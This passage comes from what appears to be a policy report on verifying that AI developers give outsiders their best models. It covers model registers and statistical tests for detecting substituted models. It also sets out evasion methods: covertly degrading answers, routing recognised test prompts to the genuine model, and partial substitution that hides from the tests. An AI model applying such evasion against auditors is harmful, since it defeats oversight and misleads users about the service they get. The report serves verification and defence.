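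Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* lists the methods Anthropic named for weakening a model's answers. Anthropic could change the prompt, apply steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal signals while it runs) or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which alters behaviour by training only a small number of weights. The model would still answer, and the user couldn't tell that it could have done better. One security argument for this is that a visible refusal lets an attacker see which attempts have failed. But hiding the change also means that honest users can't report being given weaker answers by mistake.

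Critics objected, and Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces its statement to WIRED, in which the company said "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic now visibly redirects flagged requests to Opus 4.8. It noted in the system card's 11 June changelog that an earlier version had described the safeguard's initial form.

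The public learned of this filter because Anthropic disclosed it in a 319-page document. The launch announcement had listed only the filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to distil the model. Without the disclosure, outsiders would have struggled to find the filter at all. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If that means 0.03% of requests, a verifier sampling ordinary requests at random would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of including even one affected request:

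$$1 - (1 - 0.0003)^{10000} \approx 0.95$$

A rival AI developer might run into a hidden filter every day, while a random sample of tasks might miss it. Even if the sample triggered the filter, the verifier would still have to notice that the answer was worse than it should have been. The verifier should therefore concentrate on the work that a developer has most reason to obstruct, rather than sample at random. Forethought warns that a company could aim such changes at a single group or person and withdraw them quickly. A few test accounts might never encounter them.

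### Delay, price and rationing

When a firm delays release, its staff build up a lead over outsiders. The public got its first model of the Mythos class, Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, 105 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. The delay was public knowledge for most of that time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months passed between the restricted release and the general one. If a firm has not announced its model, the evidence of a delay is in records of when staff first got access, such as account permissions and internal launch messages.

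A developer could claim to offer its most capable model to everyone but charge so much that almost nobody would use it. If a researcher's agents produce 20 million tokens a day, the output alone costs $800 a day at Fable 5.2's list price, which a well-funded rival could afford. At a hundred times that price, the same output would cost $80,000 a day. A verifier could easily obtain price lists and contracts, but deciding what price is fair is harder. It could compare the price with what the developer charges for similar models, or with what the developer spends to run the model for its own staff.

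Rate limits and seat limits have much the same effect as a high price. A rival with 1,000 researchers and 75 seats formally has access, but most of its staff don't. A developer could also give customers slower service than its own staff get. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that produces output up to 2.5 times faster at double the price, and a firm that kept such a mode for itself would finish more experiments each week. All of these limits show up in customers' logs as refused requests and waiting times, but the verifier also needs the same figures for the developer's own staff to judge them.

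### Products made for the test

Finally, a developer could give known testers better service than it gives everyone else. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. The tester then finds no problem, while ordinary users lose as much as they would with any other substitute model. This practice would show up as a difference between the results of testers the developer recognises and those of people it doesn't.

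When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score that put the model in second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and the weights Meta released to the public were different. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but many readers missed it.

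Researchers who downloaded the public weights noticed within days that the version on LMArena gave longer answers full of emoji. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons people had voted on, criticised Meta for not making the customisation clearer, and changed its rules. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. The tuned version wasn't necessarily more capable, since voters may simply have liked its style. But researchers found the discrepancy quickly because anyone could run the released weights and compare, which a rival with only API access to a shared model can't do.

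Volkswagen's deception lasted much longer. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the car's speed. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

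Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had commissioned the work. The results, published in 2014, showed one Volkswagen exceeding the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone couldn't explain the excess.

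Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014 for a software fix. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that their emissions were still too high. Regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had cheated. The road tests had revealed the gap more than a year earlier, but Volkswagen's intent was established only after the failed repair and the threat to sales.

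### Innocent causes

The product people receive may differ from the declared one even when the firm isn't cheating. Cai and colleagues note that a provider may switch models to cut costs or handle a surge in demand. Time-consuming safety work or a shortage of chips can also cause a gap. A model may even underperform on its own, without any decision by the firm. All of these can look like evasion from outside, so the verifier needs evidence of the cause.

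The Volkswagen recall suggests a good test of an innocent explanation, which is whether the gap closes once its supposed cause is gone. If a developer serves a compressed copy because of cost, it should be willing to serve the full model to a rival that offers to pay the extra cost. It should also have considered the compressed copy for its own staff. A developer that refuses the money and keeps the full model for its researchers needs to explain why.

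Unfinished safety work explains Anthropic's filters fairly well. In June 2026, Anthropic said that it had kept Fable 5's safeguards overly broad so that it could release the model sooner, and that it hoped to narrow them. It later updated the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, and explained that it had accepted the burden on legitimate users because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In October, it opened its three tiers of access for security work. Beyond this public record, a verifier could ask for the test results that showed a safeguard was inadequate, the dates of those tests, and the names of the people working on a fix. If the firm can't show that anyone is working on the problem, its claim that the safety work is unfinished starts to look like an excuse.

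A shortage of chips is harder to judge, because the developer decides how to divide them. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic planned to include the model in subscription plans for two weeks, then charge subscribers separately until it had enough capacity. A real shortage would look like this, but a firm could also create one by giving most of its chips to its own researchers. The verifier should compare usage inside and outside the company over time. If outsiders' limits fall by half while use by the firm's own staff doubles, the developer has chosen to make outsiders bear the whole shortage, even if chips are scarce.

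A government order is the easiest cause of a gap in access to confirm, because the verifier can ask the government. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after launching them, and *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes this to government directives. Confirmation would be weaker evidence when one state is verifying another state's company, because the government that issued the order may be helping the company hide a model. Even a confirmed order explains the gap only if the company's staff also stopped using the model, or if the order explicitly allowed them to continue.

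A firm may have mixed motives for sharing less than it has. Anthropic defended its filter on frontier model development partly by arguing that the filter avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing models. That may have been a sincere safety concern, but the filter also protected Anthropic's lead. Since a verifier is unlikely to settle which motive mattered more, the rule should limit the size and duration of any gap between the shared model and the developer's best one, whatever the reason for it. Evidence of intent could affect the penalty, but the developer would have to close the gap either way.

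## What firms must declare about their internal models

A verifier can't measure the gap between a developer's best model and the shared one until the developer names both. The developer has to declare its internal models in enough detail that someone could later prove an entry false or missing.

No current rule requires an AI developer to share its best model or to provide a complete list of its internal models. Laws in California, New York and the European Union that touch on internal models mainly require developers to assess the risks of using such models and tell a regulator about them. Six companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, but it doesn't oblige them to share their best models or list all their internal ones.

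### Current rules

California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models, which took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. This count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so an improved version of a frontier model is still a frontier model. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Most of the disclosure duties begin when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it "available to a third party". The developer must then publish the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. A "large" developer, with revenue above $500 million a year, must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. These duties do not apply to a model that only the firm's staff use.

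Internal models come under a narrower duty. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of "catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its frontier models. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to $1 billion in damage. The developer does not have to name each model. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a false claim that a model is the firm's best would not obviously count as one.

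New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it is closer to California's law than the original was, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) contains nearly the same quarterly duty as California's, except that the regulator must agree to any other schedule. It also requires large developers to register with a disclosure statement that lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but no models. However, the regulator may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so New York might be able to create a register of models without a new law, though a duty to share the models would almost certainly need one.

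The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model that took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies have a strong reason to sign, because regulators will assume that those who follow the code comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, requires a company's safety framework to take into account the models it is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". The company must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than its current ones. But a full risk assessment is due "at least before placing the model on the market", and a company may never place an internal model on the market.

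The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, which is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a list of models. It is unclear whether the Act covers purely internal models, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) sets out an argument that it often does. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and one of its recitals treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. Most internal models in practical use run inside a larger system of tools and software, so they would count. On that reading, the developer should also have to submit the detailed model report that the code requires when a model is placed on the market. Yet Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the high-level framework for internal-only models. The Commission can now demand more,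 since its powers to require information and access to models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The newest of the four instruments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

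- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

The accord creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". An auditor who checks how a company monitors its models during training would probably learn which models exist. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, so a rival or regulator might never see the findings.

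### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the California, New York and EU rules, as they stood in January 2026, with a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight.

One problem is unclear scope. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but it doesn't define "extensively". A developer could argue that the term doesn't cover a model used only by the twenty people who design the company's training runs.

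The rules also assess a model at fixed points, while internal models change all the time. SB 53 leaves each developer to explain how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough" to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and fine-tunes daily in February. By March it may be far more capable, though the company considered each change too small to report. At the trend in METR's chart of Anthropic's models, 29 points a year, the daily gain would be about 0.08 points, but the total would pass a three-point margin in 38 days. The developer therefore has to compare each new checkpoint with the shared model, because comparing it only with the previous day's checkpoint will never reveal a reportable change.

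The federal bill would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and weights "on request", but a gap remains because officials would first have to know which company to ask. Customers, journalists and outside researchers help reveal what a public model can do, but they have no access to an internal one, so a company could use it for years before anyone thought to ask.

This last problem is less severe for a sharing duty than for AI regulation in general, because only a few companies could plausibly have the world's best model and regulators know who they are. Regulators could order each company to list its internal models, though they would still need to check that the lists are complete.

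### What researchers would have firms disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. The report would cover every model that does "privileged" work, meaning work that shapes the firm's AI research, development or infrastructure, including models that customers can also use. The developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on tests of AI research skill, what share of internal inference compute they use, and roughly how many employees have access.

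Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may not want to disclose everything, so they prioritise four kinds of information. One is how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public models, which is close to what a sharing rule needs. The other three concern safety: which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, what safeguards it has, and how many changes to its training process a human expert reviews. They also considered asking how many internal deployments are active and how long each has lasted, but gave these lower priority. That is reasonable for a safety report, since a regulator can learn little about the danger of any one model from the number of models, but the number and dates matter most when checking that a developer has declared all its models.

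Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, wrote a single reporting standard that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. A developer would write a new report whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and could generally limit the report to its most capable or highest-risk model. This saves work, but the verifier of a sharing duty needs to check which model is the most capable, and the standard would let the developer decide that. When OpenAI had both GPT-5 and an unreleased mathematics model, it could have reported on either under this standard and left out the other.

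Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could embarrass them later. That may be true of safety reports, since an honest developer gives up little by filing them. Under a sharing duty, a developer that declared its most capable model would have to give up its lead, so it would be much more tempted to leave the model out.

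### A sample register entry

The proposals describe most parts of a register in which a developer would list every internal model it uses for real work. The model and figures in the example entry below are invented.

| Field | Sample entry | Later check that it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Model | K7, checkpoint 3 | Matching the entry to records inside the firm |
| First use for real work | 3 March 2027 | Comparison with account permissions, launch messages and insiders' reports |
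| Training compute | $5.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in total, $0.5 \times 10^{26}$ since the parent | Accounting for all the work the firm's chips could have done |
| Parent checkpoint | K6, final version | Tracing the model's ancestry and looking for missing models |
| Test scores and settings | Software 84, mathematics 77, biology 62; all tools on, up to 2 million tokens per task | Running the same tests on the internal and shared models, and testing the shared model from outside |
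| Users | 140 employees and 3 automated systems | Comparison with access logs and staff interviews |
| Hash of the weights | A short code that changes if any weight changes | Proving that the model someone tests or uses is the declared one |

The compute field needs two numbers, the model's total compute and the compute it took beyond its parent model, because related models share most of their training. Suppose a developer spends $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP on pretraining and then makes two versions of that model, each with another $0.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP of post-training. The totals for the three models add up to $16 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, but the developer's chips did only $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, because the totals count the same pretraining three times. A dishonest developer could claim that compute used to train a hidden model was part of the surplus $10 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The verifier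 can get the correct sum by adding only the compute that each model took beyond its parent.

The parent field makes it harder to leave out a single model. If K7's entry names K6 as its parent and K6 isn't in the register, the verifier has found a gap. A developer that wants to hide K6 also has to hide its descendants or lie about where they came from. But a hidden model can help to build a declared one without being its parent, for example by writing the declared model's training data. The entry should therefore also name any models that produced a significant part of the training data.

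The number of users is the weakest field, since one researcher's automated agents can do more work than a hundred occasional users. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies share their internal usage policies, which set out who may use a model, when and how. A verifier could compare these policies with the declared number. Kwon and Casper suggest triggering duties once a model has used a set amount of inference compute. For instance, an entry could be due once a model has produced a billion tokens outside training and testing. A dozen researchers, each generating 20 million tokens a day through agents, would reach that in just over four days, so even a model with very few users would need an entry. The developer could still try to pass off real work as testing.

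A dishonest developer can leave any model out of a register, but if an executive has signed a statement that the list is complete, the omission is a specific lie that one leaked message or unexplained training run could expose. The penalty must also be large enough to deter that lie. The RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and $1,000 a day for false information in the registration statement. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue, a low price for two months' exclusive use of the best model. Kwon and Casper mention stronger options: fines that grow with revenue, limits on public releases until the company complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent an internal model.

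### Models too dangerous to share

Any realistic sharing duty would need an exemption for dangerous models. A model that can break into most computer systems shouldn't go to every rival just because it is the firm's best. But the most capable model will often also be the most dangerous, so a broad exemption could cover the models that the duty is meant to spread.

SB 53 shows how an exemption can depend too much on the developer's own judgement. A developer may black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. But it doesn't need anyone's approval first, which is tolerable when it removes a few paragraphs from a report but not when it leaves out a whole model.

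A developer that wants an exemption should have to identify the model's register entry, name the dangerous ability, provide test results with and without safeguards, and explain why a narrower measure wouldn't work. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone but restricted its cyber and biology abilities, so an exemption should normally cover only the dangerous ability and leave the rest of the model available. If even that is too risky, the developer could still give access to a few vetted researchers at rival firms.

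A regulator could decide whether to approve a developer's claims, with advice from independent testers. Neither the developer nor its rivals should decide, since the developer gains from secrecy and its rivals gain from access. The technical part has some precedent. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safety classifiers, and that the testers found several ways around them. The problem is harder between two states, because each government would suspect the other of approving its own companies' claims too easily.

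Even honest exemptions could empty the duty if they last too long. Suppose a developer gets a new best model every $R$ days, and each one is exempt for its first $E$ days. Outsiders then have access to the developer's best model for this share of the time:

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{E}{R}\right)$$

If a developer builds a new model every 60 days and can withhold each one for 30 days, outsiders have access to its best model half the time. If the exemption lasts 60 days or more, the developer can obey the rule without ever sharing its best model, because a better one has always arrived by the time the old one becomes available. The rule should therefore cap the total number of exempt days a developer can use in a year, as well as the length of each exemption, so that a new model doesn't reset the total.

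A rule could also bar the developer's staff from using an exempt model for AI research, much as Brinton proposed for unreleased models in general. The developer would then gain little by exaggerating the danger. It would still need to test the model and improve its safeguards, and it should be free to use the model for defence, as Anthropic's selected partners did with Mythos Preview. These exceptions would leave some room for abuse, but if the developer had to log what it used the model for, it would find it hard to pass off months of ordinary research as safety testing.

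### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep quiet about internal models. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, call these models a prime target for theft and sabotage, including by foreign states, and doubt that the industry's current security could stop such attackers. A thief could use a register to learn which models exist and roughly how good they are. The register would also help rivals. Charnock and colleagues point out that details of a model's family could reveal a new pretraining run well before release. If a company publicly disclosed that it had moved much more computing power to internal use, its competitors might feel pressure to speed up their own research.

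A confidential register would meet most of these objections. California already restricts reports on internal use to officials with a specific need to know, and exempts them from its public records law. New York's act has similar protections, and EU law requires the Commission to keep companies' confidential information secret. Kwon and Casper cite other industries where regulators handle sensitive information, such as drug companies giving the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols before and during testing. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted assessors. The regulator might then see the full register, and the public only the number of entries and the date of the latest statement.

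The sharing duty also weakens the case for secrecy, because rivals who will get access to a model within about a month gain little from learning of it a few weeks early. Entries for exempt models and figures for training compute need the most protection. The hash is safe to disclose because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.

A central register of every company's best models would be a target for spies. Each developer could instead keep its own register on its premises, where the regulator's staff would read it. They would take away only a hash of the whole document, so that they could detect any later changes.

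Keeping the register confidential makes it easier for a developer to leave a model off it, because employees who use the hidden model can't report that it is missing from a register they have never seen. The developer should therefore have to show its staff at least the names and dates of the declared models, with code names where necessary. Staff who work with these models already know most of this, so showing it to them would add little to the risk of a leak.

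## Testing a served model from outside

A register records which model the developer must provide to outsiders, but not which model answers their requests. A customer with only API access has to infer that from the answers. One answer is weak evidence, because a language model picks each token partly at random and rarely words a long reply the same way twice. But a few hundred answers show patterns that differ from model to model. The customer can compare these with the patterns in answers from a reference, meaning a copy of the declared model that the customer trusts.

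Most of the research concerns open-weight models. Several companies host the same model, and their customers want to know whether a host has quietly replaced it with something cheaper. They can download the weights and use them as a reference, so results for open-weight models show roughly the best that outside testing can do.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that needs only text from the API. The tester sends the same prompts to the reference and to the API, collects two sets of answers, and measures the distance between the sets. The measurement depends on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same token. If $P$ is the reference and $Q$ is the API, the distance is the maximum mean discrepancy:

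$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = E[k(p,p')] + E[k(q,q')] - 2E[k(p,q)]$$

The distance is calculated from the average similarity of two reference answers, of two API answers, and of one answer from each side. If both sides run the same model, the three averages are equal and the distance is zero. If two reference answers match in 20 positions on average, two API answers in 22, and a mixed pair in 15, the distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12.

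Two sets of answers from the same model will also differ a little by chance. The tester can measure this variation by repeatedly shuffling all the answers together, splitting them into two new sets and recomputing the distance. Shuffling removes any real difference between the sets, so the new distances show what chance alone produces. If the original distance was 12 and 8 out of 1,000 shuffles give a distance at least that large, the p-value is 0.008. The tester declares the models different when the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, usually 0.05, which limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons between identical models.

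In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference. The differences were watermarks and quantisation, which compresses a model by lowering the precision of its weights.

The test is weaker when the API returns plain text, because it must compare characters instead of tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reference, it always detected GPT-4o mini and a copy of the reference with 4-bit weights. It detected the older Llama 3 8B 76% of the time and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B 75% of the time, but a copy with 8-bit weights only 7% of the time. Gao and colleagues found that models of the same family produce more similar text than models of the same size. This makes the test less useful for verifying a sharing duty, because a developer's most convenient substitute is another model from its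 own family.

They also tested 31 commercial endpoints from the summer of 2024, each one company's service for one of four Llama models. Eleven failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's service failed every time. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. That doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model, because its answers seemed less varied than the reference's, and a change of settings could also cause that.

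### One ordinary question at a time

A provider could learn to recognise these queries, because the tester sends the same few prompts repeatedly. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by sending each prompt to the API only once. They took the prompts from a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so each request looks like normal traffic. The tester repeats prompts only on their own machine, where the reference model answers each one 100 times.

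The tester then scores every answer. For each token, the tester finds its rank among the reference model's possible next tokens, where the most probable token has rank 1. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made of likely tokens gets a low score. Next, the tester compares the API's answer with the 100 reference answers to the same prompt. If it scores higher than 63 of them, its percentile is 0.63. The tester breaks ties at random.

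If the API runs the reference model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution as the other 100, and it is equally likely to land anywhere among them. Over many prompts, about a tenth of the percentiles should fall between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A different model tends to use tokens that the reference ranks low, which pushes the percentiles towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far $n$ percentiles, sorted from lowest to highest, are from being evenly spread:

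$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(u_k - \frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $u_k$ is the $k$-th lowest percentile, and the fraction subtracted from it is where that percentile would be if the percentiles were evenly spaced. A large total means the API is probably not running the reference model.

Zhu and colleagues tried this with 100 API requests per test, varying the share answered by a substitute from none to all. Averaged over those shares, the test's power against 4-bit copies was 64% for a Llama model, 59% for a Mistral model and 39% for a Gemma model. Against 8-bit copies it was 13%, 5% and 5%, and the last two are no better than raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

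The rank test is less sensitive to harmless differences than the kernel test. One provider's API dropped the space at the start of each answer, and the kernel test flagged the API every time. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the kernel test flagged it 21% of the time. The rank test had flagged it 19% of the time even without the space.

They did not try their test against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could use the genuine model for any prompt on which the substitute would produce an unusual score.

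### Substitutes that escape

Cai and colleagues examined how a provider might evade the available methods for detecting model substitution, and concluded that tests relying only on an API's output are unreliable. Asking a model what it is called doesn't reveal its size, version or precision. Classifiers that can identify different models from their writing could not tell a quantised copy from the original, and neither could benchmark scores. Substitution was even harder to detect when the provider sent only a random share of requests to the substitute.

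For the kernel test, the formula for the distance shows why. If a share $\rho$ of the API's answers comes from a substitute $R$ and the rest from the genuine model $P$, then

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \rho^2 \times \text{MMD}(P,R).$$

In the example above, complete substitution gave a distance of 12. When only 20% of requests are substituted, the distance is 0.48, which chance variation between two sets of a few hundred answers can easily hide. Outsiders can still lose a lot when the share is even lower, because a long task takes many requests.

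Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These contain much more information than the text, but Cai and colleagues found that they vary with the software and hardware even when the weights are the same. Chips round their intermediate results, so the order of the calculations affects the output, and that order can depend on the type of chip and on which other customers' requests it is processing. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and saw the log probabilities fluctuate throughout. A tester who requires an exact match with the reference will therefore fail honest providers, but allowing for the variation may let a closely related model pass.

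Honest providers also choose different temperatures, which control how random the choice of each token is, and may add repetition penalties or a system prompt that users don't see. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted the kernel and rank tests so that neither would fail a provider for such settings. With 200 requests, both adjusted tests had zero power to detect a provider that replaced 10% of its answers.

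Their own test scores how surprising each answer is under the declared model:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

The quantity $s_t$ is minus the log of the probability that the declared model gives the token at position $t$. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance that $s_t$ would have if the declared model had picked the token. A provider's settings shift the scores of all its answers together, so the tester picks the temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero. A substitute model leaves some answers with scores far above the rest. The tester counts the answers with a score $z$ above 3 and compares the count with a threshold that allows for ordinary differences in settings. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the test flags a substitute when eight or more answers out of 200 score above 3.

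This worked much better. On 26 honest endpoints the false-alarm rate never exceeded 7%. The table gives the test's power when a provider of Qwen3.8-27B replaces 10% of its answers and the tester sends 200 requests:

| Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
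| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, run by an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run on the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows are for the same old model, served by an outside provider and by the developer. Even when that model replaced a quarter of the longer answers, the test caught it 98% of the time on the provider's servers but only 7% of the time on the developer's. A developer that wanted to withhold its newest checkpoint under a sharing duty would probably serve the previous one on its own platform, which is the case where this test did worst. The short answers were also generated with reasoning switched off, so we can learn little from them about a shared model whose reasoning the developer has cut short.

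### Fingerprints

A tester can also ask questions chosen to bring out a model's peculiarities, a method researchers call fingerprinting. In active fingerprinting, the developer plants a mark in the model, for instance by training it to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. This helps a developer prove that someone has stolen its model, but it is of little use when the developer is the suspect, because the developer could plant the same mark in a weaker model. Passive fingerprinting relies on peculiarities the model already has.

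*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses very simple multiple-choice questions, such as asking a model to pick a number at random from a list. Models pick some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The tester asks five such questions repeatedly, 250 requests in all, and compares how often each option comes up with the frequencies from a trusted endpoint. Each question gives a p-value, and the method combines the five so that one very low value can strongly affect the result. With equal weights, four p-values of 0.5 and one of 0.001 combine to about 0.005.

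The method had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, including closed ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5. An audit cost less than five cents in the cases that Miao and colleagues priced. Fingerprints of other models can also help the tester identify the substitute and estimate what share of requests it answers. A hidden internal model would have no fingerprint on file, but a substitute will often be an older public model that has one.

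However, these questions are easy to spot, and a provider could send them to the genuine model. Small changes in settings can also make an honest endpoint fail. Many other fingerprints are not sensitive enough to changes in the model. Zhu and colleagues point out that their designers want them to survive fine-tuning, so that a developer can still recognise its model after someone has altered it. Such a fingerprint might show that an answer came from the K7 family in the sample register, but not whether it came from checkpoint 2 or 3.

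### The missing reference copy

The kernel test, the rank test and *API-TAIL* all used downloadable weights. Only the developer has the weights of a closed frontier model. Miao and colleagues use the developer's official API as the reference instead, which makes sense when the suspect is a reseller, but under a sharing duty the suspect is the developer and its official API is the service that needs checking.

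An independent assessor could hold a copy of the declared weights, or use them on the developer's premises. The hash in the register would confirm that the assessor had the declared weights. The tests would then work much as they do for open-weight models, and cost little. The rank test needs 100 reference answers to each of 100 prompts, at up to 30 tokens each. That is at most 300,000 tokens, or $12 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2.

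The assessor would also need the system prompt, temperature and filters that the developer uses for customers. Otherwise legitimate differences in these settings would look like substitution. When Mei and colleagues tested an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt, they flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. If the API hides the reasoning that comes before an answer, the assessor can't run the rank test or *API-TAIL*, because both calculate the probability of each token given all the text before it. The kernel test and the multiple-choice questions need only the final answers.

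With the declared weights, an assessor can carry out a thorough identity check, but it reveals nothing about undeclared models.

An assessor can check a sharing duty better by also sampling the model that staff use. The assessor would send the same prompts through an employee's account and through the public API, then run the kernel test on the two sets of answers. No weights need to leave the firm. If the answers match, outsiders are probably getting the same model as that employee. If they don't, the assessor would have to compare the two models' abilities to find out which is better. Filters could also cause a mismatch. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same weights, so they should match on ordinary prompts, but Fable's filters would make them differ on many cybersecurity prompts.

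A developer could defeat this arrangement by connecting the assessor's internal account to the shared model. The assessor should therefore choose the employees, include some who design training runs, and use their normal tools without advance notice. Even then, the result covers only the models those employees can reach, so it supports a completeness check but can't replace one.

### Detecting a change and detecting a bad start

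An outsider without a reference copy can still check whether the served model has changed. Gao and colleagues note that the API's own earlier answers can serve as the reference. Their test is too expensive to run constantly, since hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $146 a year. The same checks would cost 14 cents a year with the log-probability method of Chauvin and colleagues. This method sends the letter "x", requests a single token in reply, and averages the log probabilities over repeated requests to cancel out most of the noise. In experiments on small models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months. On Fireworks, one of the hosts, they found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints.

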